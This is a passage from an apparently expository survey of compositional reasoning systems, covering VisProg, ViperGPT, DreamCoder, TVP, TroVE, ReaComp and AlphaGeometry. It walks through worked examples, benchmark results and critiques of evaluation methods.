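A more practical test is to remove most of the experts and see whether the rest still work. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to each subject. A standard model lost about 10 percentage points, while theirs lost about 1 because in training all the tokens of a document had to choose from the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts for areas such as mathematics and code emerged without anyone labelling the documents by subject. These groups are much broader than operators like "count", and they appeared only because the designers added a constraint that encouraged them.

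Smaller units may be closer to operators. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied a Transformer trained on ten ways of editing strings. Similar operations used overlapping parts of the network, and combining those parts produced more complex functions. But *CircuitTree* (2026) points out that such work has combined at most a handful of circuits.

Useful modules can still fail if they are combined badly. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026), the experts in a robot's control system learned distinct skills, such as grasping, and used them in several tasks. The learned router could not combine these skills for new tasks, but the robot linked them better when the researchers chose the experts by hand.

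### Flexibility without a guarantee

MORSE is more flexible than a program-based system with named operators in that it can attempt an unfamiliar kind of inference without needing a new operator. Fu and Frank used the same design for school science and family relations, without writing new operators for either.

MORSE loses the argument that made named operators attractive. The induction over L(F) assumes that every operator is correct, and nobody can check that for a MORSE module because nothing specifies what its output should be. Russin and colleagues make the general point that classical symbolic systems guarantee recombination by design, while neural networks have to learn it from data.

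The training data must therefore provide some of the structure that the operator list provided. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that vision networks learned to recombine familiar properties when training included more varied combinations, and that adding more images alone was not enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, which had to practise skills in combination as well as learn them individually. When reinforcement learning omitted one way of passing results between steps, the models did worse on longer problems that needed it. Adding back examples that used it largely restored performance, and short examples helped more than long ones.

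## Language models that write programs over a fixed toolset: VisProg and ViperGPT

MORSE did not use named operators, but every training example had to be a complete tree of inferences. VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) keep a hand-written list of operators and require no additional training. A language model that can already write code generates the program, and pretrained vision models carry out the steps.

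### 31 example programs

VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) introduced in *Visual Programming*, gives the language model GPT-3 a list of example questions, each followed by a program that a person wrote. The new question comes last, and GPT-3 continues the text with a program in the same style. One of the examples is "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?" Its program has three main steps:

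1. `Loc` finds the mirror.
2. `CropRight` cuts out the part of the picture to the right of it.
3. `Vqa` asks a question-answering network what colour the curtain in that part is.

VisProg has 20 such modules. Some are pretrained networks, such as an object detector and a face detector. Others are a few lines of ordinary code that crop an image, count boxes or evaluate an expression. GPT-3 writes the program without receiving the image as input. An interpreter then runs the program line by line and saves each result under a name so that later lines can use it.

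Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 of GQA's questions about photographs. NS-VQA needed 270 program labels for CLEVR, whose images and questions are much less varied.

### One question, run in Python

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) took the idea further in *ViperGPT*. Their program generator is Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, and its programs are ordinary Python. Codex reads a description of the available functions. For each one, the description gives the name, the input and output types, a short explanation and often an example of its use. The main functions are:

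| Function | Input → output | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | image, noun → list of image patches | GLIP, an object detector |
| `verify_property` | patch, object, property → yes or no | X-VLM, which matches images with text |
| `compute_depth` | patch → relative depth | MiDaS, a depth estimator |
| `simple_query` | patch, question → text | BLIP-2, a general vision-language model |
| `llm_query` | question → text | GPT-3 |

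One of the paper's photographs shows two children and some muffins. The question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. With shorter variable names, Codex's program is:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| `image.find("muffin")` | 8 patches |
| `image.find("kid")` | 2 patches |
| `8 // 2` (whole-number division) | 4 |

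Nobody wrote an operator for fairness. Codex had learned enough about language and code to turn "fair" into a division.

### Which costs disappeared

VisProg and ViperGPT need only a handful of example programs, and none of their modules needs training for the task, so the deadlock between generator and modules never arises. The modules' roles can't drift during training either, because they were fixed beforehand. ViperGPT, for example, uses GLIP, which was already an object detector. The pretrained models did need large amounts of data, but other teams had already collected it, and the same models can be used for many tasks.

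People still choose the functions and describe them, which takes about 400 lines for ViperGPT. They also decide how finely to divide the work. In the description of `simple_query`, the designers give the example "What is in front of the horse?" and instruct the program generator, in a comment, to send questions about relations such as "behind" and "next to" directly to BLIP-2. CLEVR's language would split the horse question into several steps.

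*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) is among the later work that brings training back, adding it to VisProg using programs written by DeepSeek-V3. Training starts with programs that call a vision model once and builds up to programs with four calls, much as NS-CL began with questions about single objects.

### Loops, conditions and an operator that takes any question

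VisProg's programs are straight sequences of steps. An expression can turn a count into "yes" or "no", but the program can't repeat a step for each object it finds. ViperGPT's can. Asked for the drink with zero alcohol, Codex wrote a program that amounts to this:

```
for drink in image.find("drink"):
    name = drink.simple_query("What is this?")
    if llm_query(f"Does the {name} have alcohol?") == "no":
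        return drink
```

The loop works for any number of drinks. Python can also sort, so a program can find "the car on the left" without a dedicated operator. The unique-shape question in CLEVR required a loop, which is an ordinary statement in Python. ViperGPT's vision functions all work on single images, but a program can handle video by looping through the frames, for example to find the one in which a boy drops something and then look at what he does next.

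Python also has the advantage that language models have seen a lot of it. In *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming*, Nafar, Chigurupati and colleagues (2026) found that coding assistants could not write programs for a little-used neuro-symbolic library from its documentation. Their system uses plain Python for as much of the work as possible.

`simple_query` accepts any question in English, so a program can always pass the whole question to BLIP-2. Almost every question is therefore formally within the language, but this coverage no longer guarantees a correct answer, because the induction over L(F) requires correct operators and no function can be guaranteed to answer arbitrary questions correctly. The correctness guarantee now covers only the Python parts of the program, such as counting and division.

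### Results against the models inside

VisProg's `Vqa` module is ViLT, a network that can also answer GQA questions by itself. On a sample of GQA, ViLT alone scored 47.8%. VisProg scored 48.2% with randomly chosen example programs and 50.5% when it took the most common answer from five runs with different examples. A single run reached 50.0% after Gupta and Kembhavi curated the examples, adding four to cover failures they had seen on validation questions. Most of the gain over ViLT therefore depended on combining runs or curating examples.

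On NLVR2, VisProg scored 62.4% without any training on pairs of photographs. A version of ViLT fine-tuned for the task scored 76.3%.

Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on four tasks:

| Accuracy (%) | ViperGPT | Best rival not trained on the task | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (find the object described) | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
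| NExT-QA (questions about videos) | 60.0 | – | 63.1 |

ViperGPT outperformed the other systems that had not been trained on each task, but on GQA it scored 24 points below the best system trained on it. These tests measure how well a system handles a new task. Unlike SQOOP and CLOSURE, they don't hold out particular combinations of operators, so they provide little evidence of how well a system recombines them.

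### How much came from choosing the tools

Codex did not receive the same functions for every benchmark. For OK-VQA, the description contained only `simple_query` and `llm_query`. For GQA it contained the image functions but not `llm_query`, and the usage examples resembled GQA questions. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) asked in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* how much of ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 came from this tailoring. They gave it all the image and text functions for every task, then tried removing BLIP-2 or everything except BLIP-2:

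| Accuracy (%) | GQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone, published | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| BLIP-2 alone, rerun | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| ViperGPT, functions chosen for each task (published) | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| ViperGPT, BLIP-2 as the only function | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| ViperGPT, all functions except BLIP-2 | 31.8 | 7.7 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, ViperGPT's lead over the rerun of BLIP-2 fell from 8.7 points to −0.8. The original lead depends on the baseline, and was only 4.7 points against BLIP-2's published scores. Khandelwal and colleagues reasonably used the rerun because it has the same settings as the BLIP-2 inside ViperGPT.

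A bigger problem is that the prompts for the individual tasks were not public, so they could not reproduce the published 48.1% and 51.9%. The drop may reflect the loss of well-matched examples and other small differences, as well as the change of functions. Either way, their version lacked work that people had done for a particular benchmark.

Khandelwal and colleagues also report that, on average over four benchmarks, ViperGPT kept 84% of its performance without BLIP-2 and 95% with BLIP-2 as its only function. These percentages use a different score, in which the language model InstructGPT judges whether an answer matches the reference. With the benchmarks' standard scores, they become about 44% and 97%. ViperGPT therefore keeps nearly all of its performance with BLIP-2 alone under either kind of score, but it keeps most of its performance without BLIP-2 only when InstructGPT judges the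 answers.

The judge fixes a flaw in the standard scores, which mark "riding a horse" as wrong when the reference is "horseback riding". In a hand-checked sample of disagreements between the two scores, the judge was right 93% of the time. But the sample excluded the version without BLIP-2, and the judge is the same model that answers ViperGPT's `llm_query` calls.

With BLIP-2 as the only function, programs often consisted of a single call to it, which left nothing to compose. Code may not be essential even when a question takes several calls. Khandelwal and colleagues built an alternative in which a language model generates follow-up questions in English, one at a time, for BLIP-2 to answer. It kept 92% of the performance of the equivalent ViperGPT on open-ended questions, and scored 64.6% on multiple-choice science questions, against 47.7% for ViperGPT.

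### Wrong answers without an error message

If the detector in the muffin program misses one muffin, the division becomes 7 // 2 and the answer is 3. If it misses one child instead, the answer is 8. The program halts only if the detector misses both children, because Python can't divide by zero.

The usage examples in ViperGPT's prompt have the same weakness. One program answers "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?" If `find` returns no man, the program passes the whole question to BLIP-2. If `find` returns no backpack, the program answers "no", whether the backpack is absent or the detector missed it. Surís and colleagues describe their system as faithful by construction, which is true of the Python steps, but the output of `find("backpack")` is still a neural network's guess, and the program doesn't check it.

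VisProg displays the intermediate results of each step, so a person can check its reasoning. Gupta and Kembhavi checked about 100 cases per task this way. On GQA, the most common problem was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the questions. On NLVR2, the most common problem was the question-answering network, and they estimate that a better one could add up to 24 points.

Programs also fail more often on unfamiliar tasks. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 1–2% of ViperGPT's programs crashed on the benchmarks it was designed for or on similar ones, compared with 12% and 18% on two multiple-choice benchmarks it was not designed for.

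Vague wording causes a different kind of failure. Surís and colleagues give the request "Return the car that is on the correct lane", which can't be answered without knowing where the photograph was taken. When given the United States as the location, Codex wrote a program that looks for a car to the right of the picture's centre, and when given Britain, it wrote one that looks to the left. Even with the location, the program only approximates the request because it doesn't check which way a car is heading, so it would miss an oncoming car that is correctly in its own lane.

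Users can sometimes repair such requests by rewording them. For a task that involved labelling people and objects in pictures, Gupta and Kembhavi looked at the failures and reworded the instructions, for example from "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM", which raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7. Because they reworded instructions they had already seen fail, this shows that the errors can be repaired, but not that users would avoid them on new requests.

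### General models with and without tools

Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, can now attempt compositional questions directly. On CLEVR-Humans, one of them nearly matched a system that wrote Python programs around it. Tasks that require precise perception are harder, and one might expect tools to help with them.

Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* with six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. They ran each model alone, then with the raw output of a suitable tool, then with a "Perception Program". Despite the name, a Perception Program is a text summary of the tool's output and contains no code to run. For depth, it divides the picture into a grid and lists each cell's position and its range of depths. It also records which cells are in front of their neighbours, as long as the difference exceeds a small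 margin. The scores for GPT-5 Mini were:

| Accuracy (%) | People | Model alone | Raw tool output | Perception Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the camera moved between two views | 92.5 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 86.5 |
| Which of several points is closest | – | 52.4 | 65.1 | 81.5 |
| The same point in two views of a scene | 99.4 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 94.2 |
| Which piece completes a picture | 99.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 91.3 |
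| Locating an object | 98.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 93.4 |
| Matching points on two similar objects | 96.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 64.0 |

Raw tool output raised GPT-5 Mini's average by one point, and the text summaries raised it by about 25 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, raw output lowered the average from about 68% to 67%, and the summaries raised it to 81%. Both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so these scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do without help.

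GPT-5 Mini could not produce a useful summary itself. When shown a depth map and asked to fill in the grid, it ordered near and far reasonably well with nine cells but almost at random on finer grids.

Janjua and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how a tool presents its results. That is probably true for depth, but the two conditions they compare don't always give the model the same information. In the picture-completion task, the raw condition shows the model two completed pictures, while the Perception Program gives similarity scores for the edges of each piece. In the last task, the Perception Program gives a similarity score for each of the four candidate points, so the model has little to do but pick the highest. People chose the tool and designed the summary for each task, just as they chose ViperGPT's functions, and any mistake the tool makes carries over into the summary.

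Other teams have used reinforcement learning to train models to call image tools. Thyme, a model with 7 billion parameters, learns first from examples and then from rewards. For each question it can write code, reason in words or do both. In the comparison by Janjua and colleagues, Thyme averaged about 50% on the six tasks, against 60% for GPT-5 Mini without tools. ReVPT, also trained with reinforcement learning to use tools, had the best earlier score on the depth task, 61.6%. GPT-5 Mini scored 65.1% on it with a raw depth map and no extra training. The base models differ, so these figures don't show how much the training contributed.

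### Steps with checkable outputs

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of tool use more generally. It argues that correct tools are not enough, because the language model also has to select the right one and combine the results, and it is often unreliable at both. A bad choice early on can spoil every later step. Interfaces often require exact syntax, and the problems grow with the number and variety of tools.

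The paper offers no measurements of its own, but ViperGPT's programs illustrate the point about syntax. The printed program for finding a drink without alcohol accepts only the reply "no", so it would skip the right drink if GPT-3 answered "No, it doesn't". ViperGPT also scored lower on OK-VQA when it received all its functions instead of two. This fits the claim about larger toolsets, although the examples in the prompt had changed too.

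Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such errors as they happen. Their system, *Forethought*, handles requests that require calling software tools, for example to search files or change a booking, and does not process images. It consists of a hand-built library of reasoning steps, some written as code and others carried out by small language models. Each step has a contract, a list of conditions that its output must meet. For instance, any name a step extracts must appear in the source text, and no tool call may run until all its inputs have values. If an output breaks its contract, the system tries again, switches to an alternative or stops with an error report.

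Suppose a user asks the system to move a report to an archive folder, and then to search the report for "revenue". Forethought splits the second request into two tasks, first opening the folder and then searching the file. It takes the folder and file names from its record of the first request and the search word from the second. A language model then receives the full record of these steps and writes the final response.

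Forethought's language has conditions and loops, but every loop has a limit, so every program halts. ViperGPT's unrestricted Python can't promise that.

To measure the value of the checks, the team removed them and kept the steps:

| Average accuracy on three tests (%) | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| Forethought without checks | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| Full Forethought | 77.7 | 82.4 |

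GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the work was divided into unchecked steps than when it wasn't divided. The experiment removed together the contracts, the recovery procedures and the tests of whether a task was ready to run, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

Across five models, the median relative gain over the model alone was 32%. The best combination averaged 76.8%, about the same as the 76.7% that Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model, scored by itself. Most results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

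The gains required much of the labour that VisProg and ViperGPT had avoided. Bhat and colleagues worked through 300 scenarios by hand and expanded them into 16,502 training examples, which are in effect module labels. They then fine-tuned five 12-billion-parameter models on these examples, one for each learned step. They have not yet tested the system on unfamiliar sets of tools or measured how much work a new domain would take. A contract also can't catch every mistake. If a learned step picks the wrong name from the source text, it still passes the check that the name occurs there.

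## Systems that write their own operators

People chose every function that ViperGPT could call and wrote every step in Forethought's library. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues had described finding new modules automatically as an open problem. Several later systems write their own operators as code that combines existing ones. Their developers usually call the new operators "tools" or "library functions".

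### DreamCoder: functions that pay for themselves

The approach goes back to a system for small programming problems, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, tested on lists, text, drawings and physical laws. A typical task gives a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as lists of numbers and the same lists sorted, and asks for a program that turns one into the other. DreamCoder repeats three phases:

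1. It searches for programs that solve the training tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely.
2. It looks for code that the solutions share, and adds this code to its library as a new function if that shortens the total description.
3. It trains the neural network on the solved tasks and on random problems made with the enlarged library.

The total description consists of the library and all the solutions, rewritten as briefly as possible with the library's functions. When every solution fits its task exactly, DreamCoder looks for the library L that minimises

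−log P(L) − Σ log P(ρ | L)

where ρ is the rewritten solution to each task, and longer libraries and programs have lower probabilities.

Three short programs adapted from Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, show the trade-off. All three add 3 to a product, so they could share the function f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. Counting each number, variable, operation and function name as one symbol gives:

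| Original program | Symbols | With f | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| 3 + 4 × (3 + x) | 7 | f(4, 3 + x) | 5 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Total | 23 | | 17 |

The function f saves six symbols, and its definition, 3 + a × b, adds five. The total falls from 23 to 22, so f is just worth adding. With only two of these programs, f would save four symbols and its definition would still add five. DreamCoder measures length with probabilities instead of counting symbols, but there too a function has to be reused to save more than its definition adds.

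Shared code can be hard to spot. When written with basic recursion, a program that doubles every number in a list looks quite different from one that subtracts one from every number. DreamCoder searched about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting two such programs and found that both contain `map`, which applies a function to each item of a list. Stitch, built by Bowers and colleagues, searches directly for shared patterns. It found libraries of similar quality 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder.

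New functions can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned a function that filters a list, used it to write one that finds the largest number, and used that to write one that finds the n-th largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls. The same program written with only the original functions needs 32, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It solved nearly all the test tasks in drawing and block-building, while no other version of DreamCoder or rival system solved more than 60%.

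These functions make useful programs short enough for DreamCoder to find, but they don't let it express anything new, because a program can always use a function's definition in place of its name. Shortening programs works well for DreamCoder because its starting language already includes conditionals and recursion. New functions built from the existing ones in CLEVR's language still couldn't find the object with a unique shape or detect a shadow.

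### Transductive Visual Programming

*Transductive Visual Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to photographs. Its system, TVP, answers questions about sizes and distances, such as how many cabinets would match the combined height of a sofa and a TV.

TVP begins with five functions. They locate objects, measure their size in pixels, estimate their depth, ask GPT-4o a question about the image and check whether two boxes show the same object. Actual size is roughly proportional to size in pixels times distance from the camera. Suppose the functions return these measurements:

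| Object | Height in pixels | Depth | Relative height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 200 | 3.0 | 600 |
| TV | 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Cabinet | 280 | 2.0 | 560 |

The answer is (600 + 450) / 560 = 1.875. Comparing the pixels alone would give about 1.07.

For each question, TVP goes through four steps:

1. It retrieves up to three similar questions that it has already solved, with their programs.
2. GPT-4o writes four candidate programs, using the retrieved ones as examples.
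3. TVP runs all four, and GPT-4o rates each from 1 to 10 after receiving the image, the code and the intermediate results.
4. The best program supplies the answer. If its rating is above 8.5, TVP also stores the program in its library of examples.

TVP creates new functions from these stored programs. When at least four similar questions have solutions, a language model checks whether their programs share a pattern and, if so, writes a function for it. For instance, programs that compare the heights of two objects led to `compute_3d_ratio`. TVP then rewrites the stored programs to call the new function. All the rewritten programs must run, and at least 85% must give either the same result as before or one that GPT-4o rates as equally good. TVP also merges similar functions. In three passes through the questions, it created 61 functions, and 11 remained after merging.

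The main test was Omni3D-Bench, which has 501 questions about real scenes:

| Accuracy (%) | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Counting | Numbers within 10% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 65.3 | 60.5 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 27.2 |
| VADAR | 56.0 | 57.6 | 21.7 | 15.9 | 29.9 |
| TVP with stored examples only | 60.0 | 61.6 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 31.7 |
| Full TVP | 60.0 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 19.3 | 33.3 |

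The full system beat GPT-4o by 6.1 points. A version that stored examples but kept only the original five operators beat it by 4.5 points, so the new operators added only 1.6 points. That is eight correct answers, two on counting and six on measurement. Wu and colleagues used a single random seed, so a difference this small could be partly luck.

The trend over the three passes is somewhat better evidence. The full system improved from 31.3% to 33.3%, while the version without new functions stayed at about 31.5%. On the questions GPT-5 had rated hardest, the full system started 4.5 points behind that version and finished 6.7 points ahead.

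### Functions written before and after solving

VADAR, a 2025 system by Damiano Marsili and colleagues, also writes its own functions, but before it answers any questions. It reads a batch of question texts, proposes functions that might be useful and then writes programs with them. Wu and colleagues argue that this is guessing, because VADAR writes the functions before it is clear which calculations will recur.

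The TVP paper's figures for reuse support this, though TVP is a rival to VADAR. In its tests, 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic functions, while 36.3% of TVP's programs called only learned functions. The TVP figure probably overstates how well the learned functions apply to new questions. TVP went through the same 501 questions three times, so some of its later programs answer the questions that the functions were based on. It also rewrites stored programs to call each new function and then gives those programs to GPT-4o as examples.

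Testing on new questions avoids the first problem. Wu and colleagues took the libraries built on Omni3D-Bench and applied them unchanged to 256 questions from three other benchmarks. TVP scored 52.3%, GPT-4o 42.6% and VADAR 32.8%, even though VADAR could write functions specifically for the new questions. One function, which finds the largest object by a chosen measurement, came from indoor scenes but also worked for comparing a train with street lights. The comparison doesn't include a version of TVP with only the stored examples, so it doesn't show how much the functions contributed.

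*VTOS* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches offline for one good program for a whole task, such as counting objects in crowded photographs, instead of writing a new program for each question. A language model proposes several programs that combine existing vision tools, and VTOS scores them on labelled images. The model then writes observers, programs that examine the best candidates and report where they go wrong. For instance, an observer might find that a program counts overlapping objects twice. VTOS records these findings and uses them in the next round.

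The final program runs without a language model, which makes it cheap to use on many images. 

VTOS outperformed both fixed pipelines and other visual-programming systems on crowded scenes and unfamiliar plant diseases. Ge and colleagues expect little benefit where a single well-tuned tool already performs close to its limit. VTOS adds no operators to its tool library, so its search can only find better ways to combine the tools people supplied.

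### Are learned functions reused?

Much of the evidence against learned libraries concerns TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), a system that solves problems by writing Python. For each problem, a language model writes 15 programs. Five use functions from the library, five create a new function, and five do neither. TroVE chooses a program that gives the most common answer and adds any new function in it to the library. It also regularly removes rarely used functions.

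Wang and colleagues reported higher accuracy than a baseline that used only the basic functions. Accuracy rose from 12% to 20% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from 37% to 44% on GQA's questions about photographs. The basic functions for GQA included three from VisProg.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, reran TroVE on MATH and counted how often it reused the functions it had learned. The final libraries contained 15 functions, and only two of them were reused in a correct solution across 3,201 problems. A test for perfect squares was reused once, and a test for primes was reused twice.

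They found the same pattern in LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas (intermediate results) for later use. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions.

When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from using its library but still let it write 15 programs, accuracy improved in three of the four subjects they tested. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

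Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, then found a simpler explanation for TroVE's original lead. The baseline seems to have written only one program per problem, while TroVE wrote 15. They gave both systems 15:

| System | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, originally reported | 12 |
| Baseline, 15 programs | 24 |
| TroVE, originally reported | 20 |
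| TroVE, rerun | 22 |
| TroVE, rerun with corrected voting | 25 |

The correction in the last row changes how TroVE chooses its answer. The original code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners. Suppose the right answer, 12, gets four votes in the first group and one in each of the others. If 9 wins both of those other groups with two votes each, TroVE answers 9, although 12 has six votes overall and 9 has four. Counting all 15 votes together raised accuracy by three points. The flaw may also explain part of the earlier gain from removing the library, since that change left two larger groups instead of three small ones.

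With equal compute and correct voting, TroVE led by one point, which was not significant. Choosing the right answer from the 15 programs mattered much more. For both systems, at least one program was correct about 19 points more often than the majority vote was.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) also looked for looser reuse, in which the system copies a lemma with changes. They found that it adapted lemmas for individual problems, but saw no sign that the same lemma helped with several. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover proved 29.3% of a sample of theorems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method given the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computing, and with equal computing budgets the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%.

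### How far the objection reaches

Learned libraries may still help in other settings. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH is a poor place to look for reuse, because its problems are varied and Python's standard libraries already cover much of what they share. A language model that can write a test for prime numbers whenever it needs one gains little from storing it. DreamCoder had more to gain from a library because it started with few functions and its tasks had a lot in common.

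The re-evaluation of TroVE also used only one small language model, CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. Preliminary tests on questions about tables agreed with the results on MATH, but Sesterhenn and colleagues did not repeat the tests on photographs. They remain optimistic about agents that carry out long tasks, where earlier work suggests that stored skills can save effort.

TVP answers part of the objection, since its programs often call learned functions and its libraries work on new benchmarks. But the comparison with GPT-4o is not matched for compute, because TVP wrote 12 programs per question, four in each of three passes, and had GPT-4o rate the candidates.

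The closest baseline to an equal-budget one is TVP without new functions, which also wrote four programs at a time and used the same judge. The full system answered eight more questions correctly than this version. The comparison still slightly favours the full system, because writing and testing functions takes extra calls to a language model. A stricter test would let the baseline use those extra calls to write more candidate programs. Until someone runs that test, TVP is better evidence that a system can reuse its own functions than that reuse makes it much more accurate.

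### ReaComp: turning reasoning into a solver

In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) accept the criticism of learned tools and keep the operators fixed. Their system instead writes a new program generator in ordinary code, which runs without a language model.

One of their benchmarks, PBEBench, gives pairs of strings and asks for a sequence of replacements that turns the first string in each pair into the second. To turn "cat" into "dot", for example, a program could replace "ca" with "do". The hard version needs up to 20 replacements, and their order matters because each one acts on the result of the one before. The other benchmark, SLR-Bench, asks for a logical rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains by features such as the colour and length of their cars.

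ReaComp first collects a language model's written reasoning on about 100 tasks, including failed attempts. A coding agent studies this reasoning and writes a Python solver, testing it along the way. The solver then tries each new task, and a language model takes over only if the solver fails.

| Accuracy (%) | PBEBench, hard version | SLR-Bench, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent working on each task directly | 24.9 | 14.8 |
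| Language model with up to 32 attempts | 68.4 | 34.4 |
| Best single solver | 76.2 | 46.8 |
| All solvers, then the language model | 85.8 | 58.4 |

Extra computing can't explain the solvers' lead. On the hard version of PBEBench, the coding agent spent about $224 on computing to solve tasks one at a time, but only $0.74 to write the best single solver. The same solver runs on every task, so it is clearly being reused.

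The solvers varied a lot in quality, however. Three that the agent wrote from the same 100 examples scored between 51.8% and 74.7%. A fourth, written from the tasks and results without the reasoning, scored 24.8%, though this was a single run.

Naik and colleagues also applied the solvers to sound changes between related languages, a task they were not written for. Two solvers reached about 70% without changes, another scored only 4%, and several together reached 80.1%. When the team required compact rules, performance fell to about 30%, which suggests that many solutions handled words individually instead of finding general sound laws.

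### What people still fix in advance

Each system automates a different part of the work and leaves the rest to its designers:

| System | What it writes | Starting operators | How it accepts a solution | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | functions | basic operations for each domain, such as list functions or pen movements | mostly an exact check against the task's examples | a typed functional language |
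| TroVE | functions | Python's own functions, plus a few for tables and images | majority vote | Python |
| TVP | functions | five vision functions | GPT-4o's rating | Python |
| VTOS | one program per task | a fixed set of vision tools | score on labelled images | Python |
| ReaComp | a program generator | string replacement, or features of trains | an exact check against the task's examples | replacement sequences or logical rules |

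VADAR starts from the same basic vision functions as TVP. People also supply knowledge outside the list of operators. For example, the written instructions for TVP's judge include the formula for converting pixels to actual size.

Ellis and colleagues tested how little DreamCoder could start with. Given only recursion and a few basic functions from 1959, it rediscovered `map` and other standard list functions, but this took about a year of processor time. They concluded that starting from almost nothing is unlikely to be the best route, and recommended giving such systems richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

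The test for accepting solutions matters as much as the starting operators, because it determines which programs the system learns from. DreamCoder can usually run a program and compare its output with the correct one. TVP has no correct answers, so it relies on GPT-4o to rate the programs GPT-4o wrote. By the end, TVP had stored 304 solutions as high quality, but on its final pass it answered only 167 of the 501 questions correctly. Some of the stored programs may have come from earlier, more successful attempts, but many were probably wrong, and TVP built its new functions from that collection.

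## Geometry and formal proof: AlphaGeometry and Lean

Geometry proofs don't need a judge like the one in TVP, because a computer can check exactly whether each step follows from the earlier ones. They don't need perception either, if someone first translates the problem into precise statements about points and lines. Fu and Frank criticized pre-defined operators for limiting a system to well-defined tasks. Olympiad geometry is well-defined, and it shows how much fixed operators can do on that kind of task.

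### When the engine stalls

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced AlphaGeometry, which has two parts. The first is a symbolic engine that works out what follows from a problem's premises. Its operators are fixed deduction rules of the form

Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x)

Here x is a list of points, and Q and the Ps are relations such as "these three points are on one line" or "these two segments are equal". Whenever all the Ps hold, the engine adds Q to its list of facts. It stops when no rule adds anything new, usually after a few seconds to a few minutes.

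The team took these rules from earlier geometry software and added a component for algebra, which turns equal ratios into equations between logarithms. Suppose four lengths satisfy p/q = q/r and s/r = p/s. With capital letters for their logarithms, this becomes

P − Q = Q − R and S − R = P − S

P + R therefore equals both 2Q and 2S, so Q = S. The engine finds such consequences by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations.

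The engine cannot add new points to the diagram, so the second part, a small language model with 151 million parameters, proposes them. If the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, the model proposes a construction, such as a midpoint, and the engine tries again.

The paper's simplest example is a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof by itself, so the language model adds a point D:

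| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB = AC | given |
| 2 | D is the midpoint of BC | proposed by the language model |
| 3 | BD = DC | step 2 |
| 4 | B, D and C are on one line | step 2 |
| 5 | angle ABD = angle DCA | triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides (steps 1 and 3, and the shared side AD) |
| 6 | angle ABC = angle BCA | steps 4 and 5 |

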